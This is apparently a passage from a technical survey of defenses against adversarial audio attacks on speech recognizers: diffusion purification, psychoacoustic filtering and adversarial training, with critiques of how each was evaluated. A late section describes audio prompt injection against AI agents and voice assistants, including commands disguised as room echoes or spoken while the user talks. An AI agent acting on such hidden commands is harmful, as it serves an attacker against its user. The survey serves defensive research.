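A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its developers add varying amounts of Gaussian noise to clean recordings and train a network to predict that noise. The trained model can create new audio by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. A defender can also use the model to clean an existing recording by adding a small amount of noise and running only the last few denoising steps.

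Wu and colleagues built AudioPure on this principle, following an image defense called DiffPure that Nie and colleagues had introduced in 2022. AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model for waveforms with 200 noise steps, but normally goes only three steps into the noise. It processes a recording $x$ as follows:

1. It adds the noise of the first $n$ steps all at once, where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_n$ is slightly below 1:

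$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z$$

2. DiffWave predicts the noise in $x_n$. AudioPure subtracts part of this prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$, and adds a little fresh noise $z'$:

$$x_{n-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n-\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right)+\sigma_n z'$$

3. It repeats this removal until it reaches $x_0$, the purified recording.
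4. It computes a mel spectrogram from the purified recording and passes it to the classifier.

The constant $\beta_n$ is the variance of the noise that step $n$ adds, and $\bar\alpha_n$ is the product of $1-\beta_i$ over the first $n$ steps. On a common 200-step schedule, the first three variances are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. The combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024, twelve times the largest change the attacker could make to any sample in the tests above.

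Such noise easily hides the perturbation in a single sample, but not over the whole clip. If the attacker changes all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip by 0.002, the perturbation has a length of $0.002\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx 0.25$, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.024 in the perturbation's direction. The perturbation is about ten times that standard deviation, so a network sensitive to its pattern could still detect it. The protection therefore has to come mainly from DiffWave not reproducing the pattern when it removes the noise.

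Wu and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked recordings more alike. The proof does not show how similar the distributions are after three steps, or that removing the noise restores the original words.

Adding more noise overrides larger perturbations but also destroys more of the speech. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. The decibel values compare the attacker's limit with the loudest possible sample:

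| Limit per sample | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (−54 dB) | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 (−48 dB) | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 (−42 dB) | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 (−36 dB) | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

The best number of steps depends on how loud the attack is, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Purification with three steps also increased the time to process a one-second clip on a graphics card from a tenth of a second to about a second.

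### Tests on one-word commands

In the main adaptive test, at −54 dB, AudioPure had 84 percent robust accuracy after 100 attack steps. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked clips, reached 71 percent, and smoothing, downsampling and filtering left the classifier at 1 percent. AudioPure also reached 84 percent when the attack limited the perturbation's total energy instead of its peak. Adversarial training did better against FAKEBOB, a black-box attack, with 92 percent to AudioPure's 86.

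Wu and colleagues also tried purifying the mel spectrogram as an image. Under the peak limit, this version did slightly better than waveform purification after 10 attack steps (92 percent to 89) but worse after 100 (71 percent to 84), so a 10-step test alone would have favored the weaker version. Under the energy limit, it fell to 49 percent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the spectrogram contains too little information for good purification.

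These results are for clips that each contain one of ten words. On a second dataset, with four keywords, robust accuracy was 61 percent after only 10 attack steps, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Transcription is harder because every word has to be recognized correctly. Even if per-word accuracy were 97 percent, as it was for AudioPure on ordinary digits, only about 54 percent of 20-word sentences would be transcribed without error, assuming errors were independent.

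AudioPure combines a diffusion model with randomized smoothing to certify its predictions. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the system classified 40 percent of clips correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25, and 21 percent with a radius of at least 1. A classifier trained on noisy audio reached 39 and 14 percent at the same radii, so the diffusion model helped mostly at large radii. For a one-second clip with an RMS of 0.1, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to an SNR of 34 dB, a far stronger guarantee than most certificates for audio. But noise at this level has 25 times the energy of the speech, and the system classified only 45 percent of clips correctly with any certificate. The certified version removed the noise in a single step and took a vote over 100,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee does not cover the three-step version that reached 84 percent.

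### Gradients through diffusion purifiers

The 84 percent figure depends on how well the attack worked. Backpropagation normally stores every intermediate result, which takes too much memory for DiffPure because it runs a large network many times. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which stores only the final result and recovers the earlier ones by solving the purifier's equations in reverse. Wu and colleagues used the same method for AudioPure and wrote that it gave the attacker accurate gradients.

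In practice, the reversal is only approximate. Suppose one step lowers a value by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9. Reversing it at the same rate adds a tenth of 0.9, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. The attacker then computes the gradient at a slightly wrong point, and these errors can build up over many steps.

Researchers have since attacked image purifiers with better gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could backpropagate through the whole process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, stored the image after each step and recomputed one step at a time on the way back. For 20 steps, this cut memory use from 39 to 3 gigabytes and took about as long. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, had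 already found a similar problem in an earlier purifier. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the same limit on the perturbation throughout:

| Purifier | Source of the new test | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.4% (adjoint) | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | Kang and colleagues | 70.6% (adjoint) | 46.9% |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.6% (BPDA) | 24.1% |
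| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | Croce and colleagues | 69.7% (developers' test) | 33.7% |

Better gradients do not explain all of the drop in Kang and colleagues' test, because the attacker also had a second goal of pushing the images in the removal process away from the matching images in the noising process. With a tenth of the weight on that goal, robust accuracy was 54.7 percent, still well below 70.6 percent.

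The corrected figures may still be too high. *ADBM* (2024) points out that Lee and Kim's shortcut does not compute the full gradient, and *NADD* (2026) repeats the warning that adjoint gradients can overstate robustness. In an image test, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) backpropagated exactly through every denoising step. Running that attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points.

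Nobody appears to have published an attack on AudioPure with exact gradients, so it is unknown how far its 84 percent would fall. Errors can build up less over three steps than over a hundred. But exact gradients also take less computation when the process is short, and Kang and colleagues found short processes easier to attack. On larger photographs, robust accuracy was 12.5 percent with 50 steps and 28.1 percent with 150.

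Wu and colleagues checked that the attack had stopped improving after about 70 steps and that averaging over more random draws made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that the attack was too short or its gradients too noisy, but they cannot rule out an error shared by every gradient, which averaging does not remove.

Even the adjoint attack succeeded when allowed louder perturbations. Against five-step purification, it cut accuracy to 42 percent with a limit of 0.03 per sample and to zero with a limit of 0.05, or −26 dB. The undefended classifier had already failed at −54 dB. AudioPure therefore considerably increases the distortion this attack needs, but an attack with exact gradients might need much less.

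Work on images also casts doubt on the premise that purification restores the original input. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that a gradient attack through a purifier mainly manipulates the diffusion model into generating what the attacker wants. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that diffusion-based purifiers depend on their random noise to evade attacks and have little ability to remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers usually weaken a perturbation by smoothing it and rarely restore the original input.

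A defense that depends on randomness gives the attacker a new chance with every attempt. If an adversarial clip gets through on one random draw in ten, playing it ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that tests with a single purification underestimate this risk. They also found that averaging gradients over many draws, as EOT does, can weaken an attack on a purifier. According to *DiffBreak*, diffusion-based purification collapses when tests account for randomness and repeated attempts. *TARO* (2026) reports that *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack cut the accuracy of two standard image purifiers to zero. But that attack keeps the image perceptually similar instead of limiting the change to each pixel, so the result is not directly comparable with those in the table.

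### Longer speech

Some later defenses handle more than single words. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models both to purify audio and to detect targeted white-box attacks on speech recognizers. *WavePurifier* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) purifies spectrograms of longer utterances with a schedule that treats frequency bands separately. They report lower word and character error rates than existing defenses. The demonstration page compares WavePurifier with simple transformations such as downsampling and quantization. Adaptive attacks also defeat these transformations, so outperforming them is not a demanding test.

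### A purifier for deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector decides whether a recording is genuine human speech or synthetic. An attacker can add a perturbation to a synthetic recording to make it pass as genuine. Purification is risky because, along with the perturbation, it can remove the faint artifacts that reveal synthetic speech.

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) reserve strong purification for suspicious recordings. Their system first purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score for "genuine" falls. If the fall is unusually large for an ordinary recording, the system purifies the original much more strongly before the detector decides. Otherwise, the detector judges the original recording. Suppose a synthetic clip scores −2 and a perturbation raises that to 3. If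 light purification lowers the score to 0, the system treats the 3-point fall as a sign of an attack and strongly purifies the perturbed clip.

Kayhan and Yan report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. Three oblivious attacks raised the EER of the AASIST detector from 1.2 percent to between 47 and 62 percent. Selective purification lowered it to between 2 and 5 percent, and purifying every recording lowered it to between 6 and 10 percent. In the same tests, Kayhan and Yan's own version of WavePurifier did about as well as purifying every recording at one fixed strength.

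For the adaptive test, they used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for the whole defense, averaged over eight random draws and ran 20 attack steps. They left out WavePurifier because it was too slow. The table gives the EER under attack for two detectors, based on 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings:

| Defense | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Rounding | 16.7% | 20.0% |
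| Band-pass filter | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| Purifying every recording | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Selective purification | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Selective purification lost much of its advantage under the adaptive attack, which kept the fall in the detector's score just below the threshold for most recordings. The system therefore strongly purified only about a third of the recordings, compared with more than 90 percent under the oblivious attacks. Simple rounding did better than selective purification on AASIST.

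The true error rates under a good adaptive attack are probably higher. The identity function approximates a diffusion purifier poorly because the purifier substantially changes even clean inputs, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains. In Lee and Kim's image tests, DiffPure kept 81.5 percent robust accuracy against an attack with BPDA but only 46.8 percent against one with better gradients. Kayhan and Yan also used 100 steps for the oblivious version of this attack on RawGAT-ST but only 20 for the adaptive one, and they acknowledge that more steps or random draws could strengthen the attack.

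The purifier by Kayhan and Yan cleans the strength of each frequency but reuses the phase, which describes the timing of the sound waves, from the attacked recording. An attacker could try to put more of the perturbation into the phase, which the purifier leaves unchanged, but Kayhan and Yan did not test this. The system's slowness is another obstacle to using it, as it needed 8 to 15 seconds on average for an ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

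## Filters that remove what people cannot hear

Compression, added noise and purification all try to make an attack fail. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, set a more modest goal. They accept that a determined attacker will always find some recording that fools the recognizer, and try to ensure that people can hear that something is wrong with it. Their system, Dompteur, deletes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear and uses a recognizer trained on what remains. The approach has four premises:

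- Recognizers use sounds that people cannot hear, and attackers can hide perturbations there.
- A recognizer trained without those sounds still transcribes speech well.
- An attacker who can no longer use them has to make the perturbation clearly audible.
- Someone is listening, notices the perturbation and reacts to it.

### What the ear misses

The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a person can hear a tone in an otherwise silent room. It depends on the tone's frequency $f$, here in hertz. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, use a standard approximation, in decibels:

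$$\mathrm{ATH}(f)=3.64\left(\frac{f}{1000}\right)^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6\left(\frac{f}{1000}-3.3\right)^2}+10^{-15}f^4$$

The threshold is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, near where hearing is most sensitive.

In frequency masking, a loud sound raises the hearing threshold for other sounds at nearby frequencies. The effect is strongest within a critical band, a range of frequencies that the ear processes together. In the hearing model that Shah and Raj use, a 1,000 Hz tone at 70 dB raises the threshold to about 62 dB at its own frequency, 46 dB one critical band higher and 35 dB one critical band lower. A 40 dB tone one band higher would be easy to hear in silence, but the louder tone hides it.

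In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter sounds that are close to it in time. After the loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and during that time it misses quieter sounds at the same frequency. A much weaker version of the effect hides sounds just before the loud one.

Schönherr and colleagues' attack on Kaldi and Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo both hide perturbations below these thresholds. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that perturbations hidden in the same way made four newer networks for cleaning up speech produce unintelligible output.

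### How Dompteur works

Dompteur splits a recording into short frames and measures the level $S(n,k)$ of each frequency $k$ in each frame $n$. It then computes the hearing threshold $H(n,k)$ at the same point, including the effects of masking, with the hearing model from the MPEG-1 standard. From these it builds a mask of zeros and ones:

$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

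Multiplying the signal by the mask deletes everything at or below the threshold plus a margin $\Phi$. If the threshold at some point is 46 dB, the filter keeps a 50 dB component when the margin is 0 but deletes it when the margin is 6 dB, although a person could hear it. A band-pass filter then removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

MP3 defenses also discard inaudible detail, but they usually pass the result to a recognizer trained on ordinary audio. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead trained Kaldi from scratch on 81 hours of filtered speech. The unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate (WER) of 5.90 percent on ordinary speech and 8.74 percent on speech filtered with a margin of 0, so it had been relying on sounds that people cannot hear. The system trained on filtered speech had a WER of 6.10 percent on filtered speech and 6.33 percent with the psychoacoustic filter off. The first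 two premises therefore held for this recognizer.

Larger margins made the speech recognizer less accurate. Its word error rate rose from 5.55 percent with the band-pass filter alone to 7.83 percent with a margin of 14 dB, about 40 percent more errors. Smaller differences mean little, because Eisenhofer and colleagues trained three models for each setting and reported the best result on a test set of 333 sentences.

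### The adaptive attack

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Dompteur with a version of Schönherr and colleagues' method that backpropagates through both filters. The attacker knew the whole system and had no limit on distortion. The researchers tried to make Dompteur transcribe 50 recordings of about five seconds each as "send secret financial report". They ran up to 2,000 steps with each of four step sizes and kept the least noisy successful version of each recording.

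The noise measure was the segmental SNR, which averages the signal-to-noise ratios of 16-millisecond pieces of the recording. A negative value means the perturbation typically has more energy than the speech.

| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, perturbation not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
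| Dompteur, margin 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 13 dB | 2 of 50 | −13.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | n/a |

The original attack, which hides its perturbation below the hearing threshold, never succeeded against Dompteur. But a margin of 0, which removes only sounds that people cannot hear, gave little protection once the attacker stopped hiding the perturbation. The attack then worked on every recording and needed only 2.4 dB more noise than the same kind of attack on Kaldi. Most of the apparent protection came from larger margins, which also delete sounds that people can hear.

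Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure is the difference between the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur with a 12 dB margin, so it depends on only two successful examples.

Those two examples came from the two largest step sizes, which produce loud perturbations even without a defense. On unmodified Kaldi, the largest step size gave an average segmental SNR of −13.7 dB, while a step size one-twentieth as large gave 5.8 dB. The two successes against Dompteur were only 4 and 5 dB noisier than the average unhidden attack on Kaldi at the same step sizes. Much of the 24 dB may therefore come from the attacker's step sizes rather than from a minimum that the defense imposes.

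### Why the attack probably got stuck

The failures at a margin of 14 dB are also weak evidence of robustness, since an attack with no distortion limit should always succeed. The attacker could simply replace the audio with a clear recording of "send secret financial report", which Dompteur would probably recognize because it still transcribed about 92 percent of words correctly at this margin.

Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that 2,000 steps were enough because the attack had stopped improving, though they acknowledge that new attack strategies might succeed. An attack can also stop improving because it has no useful gradient, and Dompteur's mask causes this problem much as rounding does. Suppose the filter deletes everything below 60 dB at a given time and frequency, and the recording has a component there at 55 dB. Raising it by 6 dB would let it through to the recognizer, but the attack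 sets the gradient of every deleted component to zero, so the gradient doesn't show that raising this one would help. A larger margin deletes more components, so the attacker has less gradient to follow.

The hearing thresholds also change during the attack, because a louder perturbation can mask other parts of itself. The attack in the published code, RUB-SysSec's *Dompteur*, updates the thresholds only after a set number of steps, so it may optimize against an outdated mask between updates.

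The attack's search also seems to have got stuck. At a margin of 6 dB, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with a small step size and on 43 with the largest. Eisenhofer and colleagues noticed that small steps more often ended in local optima, where no small change improves the result.

A stronger attack could use BPDA to pass gradients to the deleted components. Alternatively, it could start from a recording of the command, which already produces the target transcript, and gradually make it more like the original audio, undoing any change that spoils the transcript. The code and trained models are public, but nobody else appears to have published an adaptive attack on Dompteur, so it is unknown how much noise the defense forces an attacker to add.

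### Music, birdsong and narrower frequency bands

An attacker can also hide a command in audio that contains no speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the test with 50 music clips and 50 recordings of birdsong:

| System | Music, successes | Music, SNR | Birdsong, successes | Birdsong, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, not hidden | 45 of 50 | 23.3 dB | 50 of 50 | 11.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 of 50 | 26.4 dB | 50 of 50 | 9.6 dB |
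| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.0 dB | 31 of 50 | −2.2 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.9 dB | 5 of 50 | −12.3 dB |

With music and a margin of 0, the attack succeeded more often than against Kaldi and with less noise. Larger margins forced louder perturbations, but the low success rates at 12 dB raise the same doubts about the search as before. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the higher SNRs for music to its wide range of loudness, and say that the attacked music sounded about as distorted as the other clips.

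Narrowing the band-pass filter had little effect on the loudness of the perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues switched off the psychoacoustic filter and attacked 20 speech recordings for up to 1,000 steps. Lowering the band-pass filter's upper limit from 7,000 to 3,000 Hz, with the lower limit at 300 Hz, reduced the average SNR only from 7.8 to 7.3 dB. The attack moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. The narrower filter reduced the number of successful attacks from 18 to 11, but it also raised the WER on ordinary speech from 5.9 to 6.4 percent.

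Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, reported much better results for a similar filter on a small recognizer for spoken digits. They trained the recognizer on audio without frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. Under attack, the WER against the attacker's target rose from 10 percent without the defense to 44 percent with it, and to 94 percent when they also kept only the slowest-changing component of the signal. But they left adaptive attacks to future work, and the Dompteur tests suggest that an attacker could easily avoid the frequencies that a low-pass filter removes.

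### What listeners heard

Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of six clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each clip came in six versions:

- the original
- a hidden attack on Kaldi
- attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB
- a deliberately degraded version, noisier than any of the attacks

Participants rated each version from 0 to 100. The version they heard explained 76.5 percent of the variation in ratings, and the effect was strongest for speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues concluded that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable.

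The 76.5 percent includes the difference between the original and the degraded version. These two had to sound very different for the test to work, and the researchers excluded people who could not tell them apart. The figure therefore does not measure how much worse the attacks on Dompteur sounded than the attack on Kaldi. The attacks may also have been louder than necessary because of the weaknesses in the search.

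The test was also easier than noticing an attack in everyday life, because participants could compare each version with the original and knew they were judging quality. Someone who hears a noisy clip once, without the original, might think it is a bad recording. Lepori and Firestone (2020) also point out that people can perceive more than they can report, so asking them what they heard may misjudge how much of an adversarial command they take in.

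### Similar filters in newer recognizers

Shah and Raj tested related ideas on the Conformer and Branchformer, two transformer-based designs. Their FreqMask feature deletes frequencies below the masking threshold, much as Dompteur does with a margin of 0. DoGSpec imitates lateral suppression, in which a sound weakens the ear's response to neighboring frequencies. For each frequency band, it subtracts the output of a wider gammatone filter from that of a narrower one. Gammatone filters model the frequency response of the inner ear.

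They used Qin and colleagues' targeted attack on 10 LibriSpeech recordings. The table shows the results for the Conformer. A low WER against the target means that the attack succeeded:

| Input to the recognizer | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attack | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel values (the usual choice) | 2.5% | 21.3 dB | 6.6% |
| Plain spectrogram | 2.3% | 15.0 dB | 3.7% |
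| FreqMask | 2.7% | 10.8 dB | 19.1% |
| Gammatone filters | 2.3% | 15.2 dB | 13.2% |
| DoGSpec | 2.5% | 8.6 dB | 0.0% |

DoGSpec forced the attacker to use a perturbation with more than four times the amplitude needed against log-mel values, and accuracy barely fell. FreqMask also seemed to help, but more than half of the difference in SNR appears with a plain spectrogram and no masking. Under untargeted PGD, FreqMask made more errors than the plain spectrogram, and DoGSpec made the fewest.

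Shah and Raj suspect that FreqMask benefited from gradient masking, because its output jumps when a frequency crosses the threshold. DoGSpec has no such cutoff, which makes its result more credible. However, the attack is designed to put its noise where people cannot hear it, and FreqMask deletes sound there. An adaptive attacker would stop trying to hide the noise, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did, and might need less of it. Ten recordings are also too few for a precise estimate.

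### Audible attacks that still work

Even if a defense makes every perturbation audible, there may be no one listening. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that some AI agents automatically retrieve audio from web pages and messages. An attacker could put a command in that audio, and the agent might act on the command before the user has played the clip.

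The AudioHijack attack disguises its perturbation as the natural echo of a room. The paper avoids psychoacoustic hiding, citing Dompteur as evidence that simple filtering removes it. Across 13 audio language models, the attack caused the intended behavior in 79 to 96 percent of cases on average, depending on the type of behavior. Music hid the perturbation best, with an SNR of about 30 dB. But the SNR compares the attack audio with a version of the recording that already had an echo, so it does not count the echo as noise. The evaluation also included no listening test. Nobody appears to have tested the attack against Dompteur, but a filter that deletes only inaudible sounds would probably leave much of the perturbation in place, since people can hear echoes.

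Other attackers accept audible noise. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on the components that turn speech into tokens for a language model. The attack aims only to keep the recording usable. Listeners gave the attacked audio an average quality score of 3.01, just above the threshold for acceptable quality in earlier research, and the paper compares the noise to that of a café or street.

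People can also notice an added voice without understanding it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which 16 people watched videos with added speech meant to mislead an AI model. At one volume, they noticed the voice in 69.6 percent of ratings but understood all the words in 4.3 percent. The same speech raised the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni to 32.3 percent, from 18.3 percent when the voice was muted.

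Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, played commands to voice agents while the user was speaking. In a simulated environment, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 69.1 percent of the time, averaged over their tests. Some of the ten methods used ultrasound, but others used audible speech that was very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language. Deleting inaudible sounds would not remove a command spoken aloud in a language the user does not understand.

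## Training models on adversarial audio

Most of the defenses so far change the audio before recognition. Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead. Developers attack the model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The finished model needs no filter and runs at its normal speed. The approach has four premises:

- A model can learn to resist small perturbations without losing much accuracy on ordinary speech.
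- Developers can afford to compute new attacks throughout training.
- The training attacks are about as strong as the ones a real attacker would use.
- Robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to other kinds.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on recordings $x$ with correct labels or transcripts $y$. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even under the worst perturbation within a limit $\varepsilon$:

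$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of recordings with their correct transcripts.
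2. Run PGD against the model with its current weights, for example for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed recordings, still using the correct transcripts, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbations, because the updated model has different weak points, and continue with the next batch.

Suppose a clip of the word "stop" has a loss of 0.2, random noise raises it to 0.3, and the worst perturbation of the same size raises it to 4. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the clean clip, training with added noise minimizes it on the noisy clip, and adversarial training minimizes it on the clip with the worst perturbation.

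### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Developers often add noise, echoes or changes of speed to their training data so that a recognizer works in real rooms. This noise augmentation takes much less computation than adversarial training, but random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. Suppose each sample in a one-second clip of 16,000 samples affects the loss equally strongly, some upward and some downward. An attacker who picks the right sign for every sample makes all 16,000 effects add up. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel, and their total is typically only $\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx 126$ times the effect of one sample. The attacker's perturbation then changes the loss about 126 times as much as random noise of the same level.

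Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, measured how much augmentation helps. They trained four recognizers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without augmentation, and ran 300 Carlini-Wagner attacks on each version. The table compares no augmentation with a mix of background noise, echoes and speed changes:

| Recognizer | Success, no augmentation | Success, augmented | Relative loudness, no augmentation | Relative loudness, augmented |
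|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 100% | −35.4 dB | −35.4 dB |
| Encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 88.3% | 74.0% | −27.2 dB | −23.9 dB |
| Encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 98.3% | 96.0% | −42.0 dB | −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | −56.3 dB | −54.9 dB |

Augmentation raised the perturbation's peak by at most about 65 percent, and did not raise it at all for wav2vec 2.0. Speed changes alone made the perturbation against wav2vec 2.0 about 6 dB louder, but this gain disappeared when the training data also included noise and echoes, so it may reflect chance differences between training runs. Pizzi and colleagues recommend augmentation as a routine part of training, but it achieves little as a defense. Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise protected DeepSpeech2 more in Olivier and Raj's tests, though the targeted attack still succeeded.

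Training on a fixed collection of old attacks also fails because the attacker can compute new ones against the retrained model. Wu and colleagues trained an enhancement network on such a collection, and it gave no protection once they attacked it directly.

### What it costs, and why transcription is harder

An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each attack step adds another pair. With ten attack steps per update, training needs eleven pairs of passes instead of one, so it takes roughly eleven times as long. A four-day run would take about six weeks. With 500 attack steps per update, it would take five and a half years.

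Developers therefore train with short attacks, which is a bigger compromise for transcription than for classification. A PGD attack can often change a one-word label in a few dozen steps, but forcing an exact sentence can take thousands. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an hour per clip in 2018. At that speed, one pass through 100,000 training clips would take more than 11 years on one graphics card.

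Transcription also involves longer recordings, which slow every pass and give the attacker more samples to change. A recognizer has to get every word right under attack, not just one label as a classifier does, and its loss depends on how the whole text lines up with the audio. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, report that full adversarial training of speech recognizers has trouble converging. They start from a recognizer that already works and fine-tune it on attacked speech.

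It is hard to train a recognizer on adversarial audio without losing some accuracy on ordinary speech. A recognizer may distinguish two sounds by one strong frequency band and thousands of faint patterns. The faint patterns help on ordinary recordings, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, which leaves it less information for recognizing ordinary speech.

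### Single-step training

The first experiments used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) tried to make a speech recognizer cope better with natural noise. For each batch, they updated the model on the original speech features, computed FGSM perturbations, and updated it again on the perturbed features.

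On Aurora-4, a test with several kinds of noise and two microphones, this lowered the average WER from 11.05 to 9.49 percent. Most of the gain came from noisy speech recorded with a different microphone. On clean speech, the WER rose from 3.21 to 3.51 percent. In a variant where the recognizer also learned from a second model trained on clean speech, FGSM perturbations lowered the WER from 9.70 to 8.50 percent, while perturbations of the same size with random signs lowered it only to 9.48 percent. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters even when the goal is robustness to ordinary noise.

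Sun and colleagues did not test the recognizer against attacks, but *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports such a test. Attacks of this type raised an ordinary recognizer's WER to 90 percent. Single-step training reduced that to 55 percent and also lowered the WER on regular speech by 1.8 percentage points. In keyword spotting, where a device listens for a few set words, *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) describes FGSM retraining mainly as a way to reduce false alarms and missed words. Olivier and Raj consider FGSM training much less robust than PGD training.

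### Strong attacks on spoken commands and other labels

Adversarial training works best on short clips with few labels. In *VIC-KD*, Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) trained four networks on the 35 words of Speech Commands with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that lowers the loss on the ordinary clip and separately penalizes any difference between the outputs for the ordinary and the attacked clip. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a set of white-box attacks that adjust their own step sizes. The attacks could change each sample by at most 0.0015, or about −56 dB relative to the loudest possible sample.

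| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | TRADES, clean | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 94 million | 97.5% | 2.7% | 95.8% | 90.6% |
| WavLM | 94 million | 97.4% | 0.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| XVector | 80,000 | 94.5% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| TC-ResNet | 68,000 | 93.5% | 0.1% | 93.0% | 77.3% |

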